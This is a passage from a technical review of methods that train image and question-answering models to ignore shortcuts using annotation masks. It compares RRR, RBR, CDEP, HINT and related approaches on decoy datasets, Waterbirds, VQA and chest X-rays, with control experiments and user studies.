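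The difference follows from how the methods use a mask. The forty counterexamples are extra images among 60,000, and each counts as much as any other image. In a penalty method, a mask adds a separate term to the loss, and $\lambda$ can make that term as large as necessary. Making several copies of each counterexample would narrow the gap.

RRR's result is better than the 2017 experiments on Toy Color would suggest. In those experiments, the network needed masks on about 1,000 images unless every batch included some. In this comparison, 48 masks were spread at random, so only about one batch in five would contain a masked image. The networks, images and training schedules all differed, so the reason RRR did better is unclear.

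*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for a network that learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Its version of Decoy MNIST puts a square in each corner of every image, so the shortcut is always in the same place. The squares lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. After one epoch of ordinary training and 17 epochs of fine-tuning with masks on just 189 images, the model was within 1.7 points of the original accuracy.

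In both experiments, the shortcut looked much the same in every picture. A few dozen examples can be enough for a shortcut like a grey square, but one that varies from image to image would probably need more.

### Correcting a model after training

People usually find a shortcut only after they have trained the model. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the network on labels alone for 50 epochs, until it relied heavily on the squares, and then switched on the correction.

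RRR, RRR with Grad-CAM, HINT and counterexamples all recovered test accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not. When the correction started, RRR's right-reasons loss shot up and its accuracy dropped suddenly before rising sharply. Friedrich and colleagues think better tuning would probably smooth this out, and they assume the same about RBR.

In the two-feature logistic example, RRR's penalty was largest on confident predictions, where RBR's almost vanished. This suggests a more specific reason for the contrast. After 50 epochs the network fits 99.9% of its training images and is presumably very confident about most of them, which would explain the jump in RRR's loss. For RBR, a $\lambda$ large enough to affect the confident examples would make the penalty on uncertain ones enormous. If this is what happened, no single $\lambda$ would suit RBR well at this stage, and more tuning would have limited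 benefit.

CDEP's failure has no comparable explanation. Its $\lambda$ of 1,000,000 came from runs that applied the correction from the start of training, and that value may be far too large for a network that already depends on the square.

### Tuning and running costs

RRR was the most stable method across the range of $\lambda$ values. RBR and CDEP needed very large values because their right-reasons losses were tiny at $\lambda=1$, and these large values made the updates more erratic from batch to batch. The methods based on Grad-CAM became unstable when $\lambda$ was large. Training sometimes collapsed entirely, most often with RBR, HINT and CDEP.

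Friedrich and colleagues capped the right-reasons loss at a fixed maximum, mainly for RBR and for RRR with Grad-CAM, so that they could use large values of $\lambda$ without exploding gradients. The maximum is one more setting to choose. If the program replaces larger values with the maximum, the loss is constant above that point, so it stops correcting the model where the explanation is worst.

The next table gives the values of $\lambda$ they chose and the training time for 50 epochs, as a multiple of the plain model's time of about 95 seconds. All runs used one NVIDIA Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics card.

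| Method | $\lambda$, MNIST | $\lambda$, Fashion | Time, MNIST | Time, Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | – | – | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| HINT | 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| CDEP | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| RRR | 10 | 100 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| RBR | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10.5 | 12.7 |

RBR is by far the slowest method, and searching for $\lambda$ multiplies the difference. If the researchers tried every power of ten from 0.01 to 1,000,000 with five seeds each, tuning on Decoy MNIST took about 12.6 hours of computing time for RBR and 6.2 hours for RRR. That is manageable for 28×28-pixel images and a network with two convolutional layers, but Friedrich and colleagues consider RBR infeasible for larger image datasets.

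Adding counterexamples only doubles the training set and the running time here, because each image gets one copy. The method also has no penalty strength to tune.

### Is there really "no free lunch"?

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that changing one part of a method does not guarantee improvement on every criterion. The results support this in the narrow sense that no method ranked first on every criterion. RBR was the most accurate on Decoy MNIST but the least robust to bad masks, while counterexamples were the fastest but needed the most annotations.

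The results favor RRR. It fully restored accuracy on both datasets, was unaffected by arbitrary masks, worked well with half masks, needed very few masks, repaired a trained model and was the easiest to tune. Its drawbacks were a fivefold increase in training time, the initial drop when switched on late, and maps from other explainers that still highlighted the corner. Among these six methods, RRR is the default choice for a small convolutional network and a shortcut that is easy to outline. Counterexamples are the natural alternative when complete masks are plentiful or the model is not differentiable.

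RBR is harder to justify because it beat RRR only on Decoy MNIST, by 0.3 points. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST it was 1.8 points worse, and it took more than twice as long to run. The influence-function term may still help on other data, but these tests give little reason to use it.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining counterexamples with a penalty method, since a loss term could make up for the weakness of counterexamples when masks are incomplete. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) has since tried this kind of hybrid, running RRR on batches of counterexamples, alongside RRR and CAIPI on their own, to classify gender from photographs. The masks come from existing outlines of people in MS COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and mark everything outside the person as wrong for the model to rely on.

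### When the decoy fills half the image

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) built a harder Decoy MNIST in which the shortcut fills half of the picture instead of a 4×4 square. A plain colour that gives away the label sits next to the digit, and the two swap places at random. In the test images, the colour belongs to a different, randomly chosen digit, so it misleads a model that uses it.

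They trained a network of three fully connected layers and compared RRR's input-gradient penalty and CDEP with methods that alter the marked region during training. One method adds random noise to the marked half, much as counterexamples do. Another searches for the change to the marked half that most harms the prediction and trains the network to withstand it. They left out RBR because its code was not public and its influence-function term is hard to implement. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, for all digits and for the digit on which each model did worst.

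| Training method | All digits | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Random noise in the marked half | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Worst-case changes to the marked half | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |

RRR still helped a great deal but no longer came close to full recovery. CDEP had no effect. Heo and colleagues note that their dataset differs from the one in the original CDEP experiments, which probably explains the discrepancy. The result also fits the test with arbitrary masks, where CDEP's success on the small square seemed to depend little on the mask.

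The weak result for random noise has a neat explanation. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the correct answer $y$, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus some noise with variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that linear regression with noise added to the irrelevant features gives them a combined weight of

$$\frac{D}{D+K}$$

and gives the relevant feature the remainder. With $K=10$, the shortcut's share is 9% for one irrelevant feature, 62% for 16 of them, as in a decoy square, and 98% for 392, half of a digit image. The model can average over many noisy pixels that all carry the same information, and the noise cancels out. Counterexamples that replace the marked pixels entirely avoid this problem, because nothing of the shortcut is left to average. Anyone who makes counterexamples by adding noise to a large background should keep it in mind.

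Heo and colleagues also measured the gradients after training. With the gradient penalty (RRR), the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half, because the penalty had flattened the model's response to the whole image. With a method that guards against all changes within a set range, the gradient on the decoy half was much larger, at 6.7, but only 5% of the gradient on the digit half. RRR was better at reducing the absolute size of the decoy gradient, and the second method at reducing its relative size. Combining them reduced both, which is how Heo and colleagues explain the jump to 96.9%.

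These models had favourable tuning as well, since the validation images also had misleading colours.

### Deeper networks

The benchmark's network for the decoy images has two convolutional layers, and methods that work there may not work in the much deeper networks used for real photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared RRR and RBR on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, using X-rays with planted text tags. In 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" marked the healthy cases and "XYZ" those with pneumonia. In 8,260 knee X-rays, a different string marked each of five grades of osteoarthritis. After training, the researchers swapped or shuffled the tags in the test images and measured how much performance changed.

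They found that in a ResNet-18 trained with RRR or RBR, the later activation maps (the outputs of its convolutional layers) could still be active where the tag was, despite the penalty on input gradients. This does not prove that the prediction depends on the tag, because later layers can ignore an active region. Swapping the tags tests that dependence more directly.

Their alternative, the targeted activation penalty (TAP), works on the activations themselves. It scales the annotation mask down to the size of several convolutional layers, widens the marked area slightly, and penalises any activation inside it:

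$$L_{\text{exp}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert \mathcal D(M,l)\odot A^{l}\big\rVert_1$$

Here $A^l$ is the activation map of layer $l$, summed over channels, $\mathcal D(M,l)$ is the scaled mask, and $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. The network computes its activations anyway, so training needs only first-order derivatives. On VGG-16, TAP trained almost as fast as the plain model, at 11.8 steps per second, and used no extra memory. Zhang and colleagues report that TAP performed comparably to or better than RRR and RBR.

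TAP works only with convolutional networks, where each cell of a layer corresponds to a place in the image. It also suppresses everything the network detects in the marked area, so it would do more harm than RRR if the mask covered part of the object.

No one appears to have rerun all six methods on newer architectures such as vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches through attention. Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. The benchmark's Grad-CAM methods would not carry over to them, though RRR's loss would. However, RRR's lead was measured on a network with two convolutional layers, and it might not hold on a transformer.

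## Comparisons of annotation type, explainer and annotator

The six methods in the benchmark differ in several ways at once. For example, RRR and HINT use different explainers and opposite kinds of mask, so either difference could explain a gap between their scores. Other experiments come closer to changing one factor at a time.

### Marking wrong regions or right regions

*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compares two kinds of mask on Fashion-MNIST images with added squares. One marks the square as a region to ignore, and the other marks the garment as a region to use. Both were tested with the same network and the same explainer, Grad-CAM. The "random" version of the dataset puts the squares in random corners, as in Decoy Fashion-MNIST, while the "class-wise" version puts them in the same place in every image of a class.

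The explanations were scored with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the highlighted and marked areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. The score should be high for the garment and low for the square.

| Dataset and measure | No masks | Garment marked | Square marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Dice with garment | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Random, Dice with square | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
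| Random, accuracy (%) | 87.65 | 85.20 | 85.53 |
| Class-wise, Dice with garment | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Class-wise, Dice with square | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Class-wise, accuracy (%) | 88.00 | 84.50 | 86.21 |

Marking the square instead of the garment produced maps that matched the garment much better and models that were slightly more accurate. Hagos and colleagues conclude that collecting annotations of wrong regions is more valuable.

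The accuracy figures only weakly support this. The model trained without masks was the most accurate on both datasets, so the squares did no visible harm, unlike in the six-method benchmark. The test images also contained squares, and the paper does not mention breaking any link between square and class. The figures therefore show how much each mask reduces accuracy, but not how well it protects against a shortcut. On the random version, marking the square led by only 33 of 10,000 test images, with one trained model per condition.

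The Dice scores for the square are even less informative. The square has 16 pixels, so a map that highlighted all 784 pixels of the image would score $2\times16/(784+16)=0.04$, and all six models scored between 0.02 and 0.05. The loss, as printed, penalises whatever Grad-CAM highlights inside the mask, which would push the model away from the garment when the garment is marked. But the Dice score for the garment went up, so the code presumably used a different loss from the printed one.

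A cleaner comparison comes from Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers with a loss that contains a reward and a penalty, and then removed each in turn. If $\Phi_p$ is the explanation's value at position $p$, between 0 and 1, and $S$ is the region marked as right, the right-reasons loss is

$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\;-\;\frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

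The first term rewards high values inside $S$, and the second penalises high values in the rest of the image, $\bar S$. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, on three test sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard ImageNet models misclassify, ObjectNet varies backgrounds and viewpoints, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures.

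| Training | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 |
| Reward and penalty | 24.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| Penalty only | 24.1 | 42.1 | 34.4 |
| Reward only | 19.1 | 41.7 | 35.1 |

On ImageNet-A, the penalty alone did as well as both terms together, while the reward alone gave less than half the gain. The reward mattered more on ImageNet-R, where backgrounds are often plain. This fits the view that penalties help most when the background is misleading. However, Elisha and colleagues gave the penalty more than twice the weight of the reward and did not report how much results varied across repeated runs. Both terms use the same mask, so the comparison is between loss terms and does not show which region an annotator should outline.

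### Several explainers in one loss

In the benchmark, each RRR variant cleaned up the maps of its own explainer more than those of others. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried to fix this by training on several explainers at once:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_i\lambda_i L_{\text{exp},i}$$

Each $L_{\text{exp},i}$ is the right-reasons loss of one method and has its own weight. The experiments use the same network and decoy datasets as the benchmark. The table shows the wrong-reason score (the share of the decoy square that the explainer highlights) for four explainers on Decoy MNIST, with test accuracy in the last column. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

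| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| HINT | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 | 96.6 |
| RRR and RRR with Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
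| RRR and RBR | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 98.9 |
| All three penalties | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 |
| RRR and HINT | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 27.4 | 94.4 |

RRR alone already removed wrong-reason attributions from the maps of integrated gradients, a closely related explainer that averages input gradients along a path from a baseline image. Adding the Grad-CAM penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score from 13.3% to 3.1%. No combination brought the LIME score below 27%. Some of that score may be noise from LIME itself, but the tables give no wrong-reason score for a network trained without squares, which would show how much.

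The cleaner maps did not come with better accuracy. Adding HINT to RRR improved the Grad-CAM and LIME scores but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. HINT alone raised accuracy but made the Grad-CAM score worse than the plain model's. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the best combination, RRR and RBR, reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for RRR alone. Adding the Grad-CAM penalty to RRR lowered accuracy to 86.9%.

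RRR matched a clean network on these datasets, so combining explainers had almost no room to improve on it. A combination might help more against a harder shortcut. For now, the reason to combine explainers is that people will inspect the model with several tools and want the maps to agree. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting point out that each extra explainer requires more computation.

### Losses, explainers and layers on photographs

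*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. It uses bounding boxes instead of exact outlines because boxes take far less work to draw. It compares four right-reasons losses, each defined for an explanation map $A$ and a box mask $M$ with ones inside the box. $A^+$ keeps only the positive values of $A$, and a hat means the map is divided by its largest value (for $\hat A$, its largest absolute value).

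| Loss | Formula, up to constant factors | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $-\sum M A^+ / \sum A^+$ | Raises the share of the map inside the box |
| L1 | $\sum\lvert M-\hat A^+\rvert$ | Fills the box evenly and clears the outside |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | $-\sum M\log\hat A^+$ | Fills the box and ignores the outside |
| RRR* | $\sum(1-M)\hat A^2$ | Clears the outside and ignores the inside |

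RRR* applies RRR's penalty to any explainer's map. The losses differ, for example, when a map highlights only a bird's beak inside a box around the whole bird. The Energy loss and RRR* are then already at their minimum, while L1 and cross-entropy keep pushing the map to cover the rest of the box, including the background in its corners.

Rao and colleagues measured classification with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They measured explanations with the energy-based pointing game (EPG), which is the share of positive attribution inside the box, and intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the thresholded map and the box divided by the total area they cover. They varied $\lambda$ and the number of training epochs, and kept every model that no other model beat on all three measures.

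The Energy loss gave the best EPG scores and L1 the best IoU scores. The first result is unsurprising because the Energy loss is the negative EPG score. A less circular test used exact object outlines, available for some of the VOC test images. Within the bounding boxes, Energy-trained models put more of their attribution on the object itself than L1-trained models did.

The Energy loss also coped better with sloppy boxes. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, its results barely changed, while those of L1 got markedly worse. Few boxes were necessary. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images, just 25 pictures, the EPG score rose by up to 23 points and F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. (The researchers raised $\lambda$ when boxes were scarce, so that the right-reasons loss kept its overall weight.)

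The comparison of explainers is less controlled, because each explainer was used with a different version of ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 used the input multiplied by its gradient. The $\mathcal X$-DNN variant used integrated gradients, which it can compute exactly in one backward pass. The third was a B-cos network, whose own computation gives each pixel's contribution. When the researchers applied the loss at the input layer, the best EPG scores were 55.8 for the ordinary network, 62.3 for $\mathcal X$-DNN and 71.7 for B-cos, with F1 scores of 69.0%, 68.9% and 79.4%. This shows that B-cos networks are easier to guide at the pixel level, but the effect of the explainer can't be separated from that of the architecture.

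The loss worked well for all three networks at the final layer, where Grad-CAM gave similar results to each network's own explainer. Applying the loss deeper in the network also takes less compute. In the B-cos network, guiding an intermediate layer improved the input-level maps about as much as guiding the input itself, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

Elisha and colleagues held the network fixed while they changed the explainer. With ViT-B, Grad-CAM gave 25.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 43.3% on ImageNet-R. AttnLRP, which passes the class score back through a transformer's layers and divides it among the inputs, gave 27.8% and 48.5%. The choice of explainer therefore changed accuracy by about two to five points.

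### The Waterbirds test

VOC and COCO have similar training and test images, so a model that stops using context can lose accuracy on them. Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between better maps and better F1 scores. They tested protection against a shortcut on Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. The test images also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

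They put boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They also removed the mismatched groups from the validation set, so that model selection could not use information about the shortcut. The table shows percent accuracy before training with the Energy loss (mean of two runs) and after (mean of four runs).

| Network | Layer | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
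| B-cos | Input | 43.4 → 56.1 | 37.2 → 40.4 | 68.7 → 71.2 |
| B-cos | Final | 43.4 → 53.1 | 37.2 → 41.0 | 68.7 → 71.1 |
| $\mathcal X$-DNN | Input | 38.6 → 49.2 | 39.8 → 47.0 | 69.1 → 73.1 |
| $\mathcal X$-DNN | Final | 38.6 → 54.2 | 39.8 → 42.5 | 69.1 → 71.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Input | 53.7 → 47.9 | 39.6 → 42.4 | 70.8 → 71.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Final | 53.7 → 60.7 | 39.6 → 56.1 | 70.8 → 78.1 |

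The paper's main results are for the B-cos network guided at the input, with waterbirds on land labelled the "worst group". Accuracy on that group rose by 12.7 points. But the network was less accurate on landbirds on water, both before and after guidance, so its true worst-group accuracy rose by only 3.2 points.

The ordinary ResNet-50 guided at the final layer did best, with a worst-group gain of 16.5 points. The same network got worse on waterbirds on land when guided at the input. B-cos guided at the input had produced the best-placed maps on VOC, so map quality poorly predicted which setup would give the most protection. The spread is large (7 points on landbirds on water for the best setup), but the best setup's lead over the others is larger.

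Even the best of these models still misclassified about 40% of the mismatched birds, compared with at most 3% of the matched ones. More boxes might help, but the experiment stopped at 1%. It also left out RRR*, so it provides no evidence about RRR's own penalty.

### Corrections from real people

A program generated the masks in the decoy experiments. People drew the boxes in VOC and COCO, but they did so to outline objects, not to judge explanations. Enlarging a box always keeps the object inside it, so the test with enlarged boxes covers loosely drawn boxes but not misplaced ones.

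Simulated masks therefore leave out most of what an annotator does in XIL: noticing that an explanation is wrong, finding the right region, and resisting the model's suggestion when it looks plausible. Human errors also tend to fall on the hardest images, not at random. Hagos and colleagues acknowledge that their masks were perfect and recommend user studies.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, ran two such studies to test whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations affects their corrections. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underrated it. But unlike in XIL, its participants chose which examples to inspect and could not correct the system.

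In the new studies, participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face. A blue box showed where a classifier had supposedly found the face, but participants did not know that the classifier did not exist. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place, and could not resize it. Wrong boxes overlapped the face's true box by 25% or not at all.

The first study had 359 participants, who each judged 40 images. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. The second study, with 354 participants, had two sessions of 40 images with a fake model update in between. Accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session. The second session was identical for everyone, with 60% accuracy.

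The order in which participants saw the errors made very little difference. Their final boxes covered on average 75–76% of the true box in every group of the first study, and 78% in every group in the second study's second session. The clearest effect of order was on difficult images with a wrong box, where the boxes of participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped with the wrong box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Trust ratings did not differ between groups in either study.

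A few differences in accuracy were statistically significant but small. On wrongly placed boxes in the first study, for example, average coverage was 70% in the group with falling accuracy and 67% in the constant group. With about 13,000 judgements per study, even differences this small can reach significance. Image difficulty had a much larger effect, with 88% coverage on easy images and 62% on difficult ones in the first study.

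Some participants in the second study probably also showed a different bias, accepting a partly right box or moving it too little. Participants' boxes overlapped with the model's wrong boxes by 31% on average. If everyone had moved each box exactly onto the face, the overlap would still have been about 19%, because three-quarters of the wrong boxes were partly right. This bias would matter in XIL, where explanations are often only partly wrong.

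Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for XIL, and their data support this for a simple task that needs no expertise. But nobody trained a model on the corrected boxes, so the studies cannot show whether corrections of this quality would remove a shortcut. The participants also knew they were looking for a face. It is harder to look at a heat map for a horse and realise that a copyright tag matters.

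### Masks from segmentation models

Reusing existing masks is one way to avoid the annotation work. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains vision models to match their attention to the segmentation masks that many image datasets now include. A segmentation model can produce masks for datasets that have none.

Elisha and colleagues directly compared human and automatic outlines by running RobustViT, an older fine-tuning method, once with human-annotated outlines and once with outlines from TokenCut, which finds the main object without human labels. They tested the models on SI-Score, a synthetic benchmark that changes an object's position, rotation or size. Across three transformers, the human outlines gave 0.2 to 1.5 points more accuracy than TokenCut's. On rotated objects, ViT-B rose from 40.3% to 51.7% with human outlines and to 50.3% with TokenCut, so the automatic outlines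 kept almost 90% of the gain.

They also tried GroundedSAM, which segments the objects named in a text prompt. When prompted with the class label, it produced masks that worked almost as well in their own loss as the true object outlines.

Their main proposal replaces the outline of the whole object with several "concepts", such as a bird's wings and long beak. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists concepts for each class, GroundedSAM finds them in each picture, and the mask combines all the regions it finds. They fine-tuned on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. ViT-B reached 26.1% on ImageNet-A with concept masks and 24.1% with true object outlines. On ObjectNet it reached 42.3% and 41.7%, respectively.

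Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts supervise a model better than outlines. However, another table in the paper, with the same starting accuracy on ImageNet-A, gives 24.1% for the concept method too. The concept method's two results differ by as much as its advantage over outlines, so the safer conclusion is that concept masks work about as well as human outlines.

Automatic concepts can mark a shortcut as a right reason, a risk that object outlines do not carry. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that concepts can include useful context, such as water for recognising ducks. On Waterbirds, however, water is the shortcut, and the loss would reward the model for using it. Their procedure discards concepts that rarely appear in pictures of the class, but this would not remove a shortcut, which appears often. A person still has to check the concepts, although reading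 a few words per class is much quicker than drawing masks.

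## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model: control experiments and theory

Even when accuracy rises after training with masks, the masks may not be the cause. In the six-method benchmark, for example, CDEP gained almost as much from meaningless rectangles as from correct masks. Researchers can check this by repeating the training with useless annotations. If the gain remains, it comes from a side effect of the extra loss term.

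### Random annotations in visual question answering

HINT, which rewards a question-answering model for ranking the regions of a picture as people do, failed this check. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) used it to train models on human attention maps and on useless ones. They did the same with self-critical reasoning (SCR), a related method that penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

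The "irrelevant" annotations replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, which rewards the model for using whatever people ignored. The "random" annotations gave each region a random score between 0 and 1. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. The common answers differ between training and test data in VQA-CPv2, but hardly at all in VQAv2.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training set | VQA-CPv2, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
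|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human annotations | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human annotations | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty on every answer, no annotations | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Both methods gained eight or nine points on the VQA-CPv2 test set, whichever annotations they used. The differences between versions of each method were not statistically significant. The random scores worked just as well when the researchers drew new ones in every epoch, so the gains did not depend on directing the model to the same regions throughout training.

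Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by making the model rely less on which answers are common. All the versions fit the training data less well than the plain model. Relying less on common answers improves results on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers change between training and test, but worsens them on VQAv2, where the common answers stay useful.

To test this, they replaced the annotations with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. A correct answer with predicted probability $p$ then has a loss of $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$, so the model cannot become confident. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training set raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

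On VQA-CPv2, the human annotations improved the explanations a little without changing the accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that affected it most was among the three most relevant regions. Human annotations gave the best results on this measure, but even with them, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded.

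One objection is that the human annotations were poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the usual training and test sets include many questions for which the relevant visual information is missing. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching objects by position marks an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marks 2.6, so more than half of the objects matched by position are irrelevant. If the annotations in other datasets are as noisy, a method could fail the random-annotation check because it had little to learn from.

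### A method that passes the check

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted the criticism of earlier methods and looked for a method whose gains depend on the annotations. Their method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the label loss. The table shows the effect of each term alone on the same model, UpDn, using CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated pictures with exact masks. Accuracy is in percent, measured on a test set with a different mix of question types from the training set.

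| Added term | What it trains the model to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8 |
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly when only the important regions remain | 40.9 |
| Uncertainty | Give every answer the same probability when only unimportant regions remain | 38.3 |
| Invariance | Have no input gradient on unimportant regions | 38.9 |
| Alignment | Match its input gradients to the human importance scores | 41.6 |
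| All four (VisFIS) | – | 43.8 |

With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3%, below that of the model trained on labels alone. On two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS also raised accuracy, from 31.8% to 34.9% on GQA and from 28.8% to 31.2% on VQA-HAT, which uses human attention maps. Random annotations lowered accuracy on both datasets.

Only part of VisFIS's 7.0-point gain on CLEVR-XAI comes from the human annotations. A version of the sufficiency term that keeps random regions needs no annotations, and it reached 39.1%, which leaves 4.7 points attributable to the annotations. The gain was also smaller with LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, where accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

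HINT reached only 38.0% in the same test on CLEVR-XAI, but VisFIS's alignment term, which also compares input gradients with human scores, reached 41.6% on its own. The VisFIS term measures how similar the two sets of scores are, whereas HINT compares only their order. HINT's failure with random annotations may therefore be better evidence about its loss than about human annotations in general.

### Controls on text

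Results on text are mixed. *ER-Test* (2022) evaluated language models trained to focus on the words that people marked as important, on two tasks and six datasets. It used unseen datasets, contrast sets (in which small edits change the correct label) and functional tests of particular skills. The supervision had little effect on test data that resembled the training data, but it sometimes gave large gains on other data, even with few annotations. Such gains are not enough to show that the annotations mattered, since random annotations also produced them on VQA-CPv2.

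In relation extraction, where a model identifies how two things in a sentence are related, some systems learn from written explanations of the labels. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) reports that randomly corrupting these explanations did not significantly change their effect. The study attributes the benefit to the extra text, which gives the model more context to adjust during training. Automatically generated context gave comparable results. These systems take the explanations as input and have no right-reasons loss, so the result is only indirect evidence about masks.

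### Accuracy and heat maps on chest X-rays

Even if correct annotations improve a model, its heat maps may be a poor guide to how much it has improved. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using two sets of chest X-rays in which they controlled how strongly a shortcut predicted the label.

In one set, the task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. One collection supplied 90% of the patients with the condition in the training data, and the other supplied 90% of them in the test data. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly. In the other set, the task was to detect pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

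The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. "Overlap" is the intersection over union of the mask and the strongest input gradients. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
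| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

GradMask is a variant of RRR that penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask in a copy of each image and trains the network to represent the original and the copy similarly.

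Accuracy and overlap often did not improve together. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff had the best AUC but a lower overlap than the plain model, while GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC no better than guessing. On the heart images, training on shuffled copies gave the best AUC without improving the maps. But on an artificial dataset whose shortcut was a small box in a corner, models with better maps generalised better.

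Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one region of the image. For example, a difference in contrast between two hospitals would affect the lungs as well as the edges. No mask could then separate the shortcut from the evidence, as with the coloured digits in ColorMNIST. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets and large shifts.

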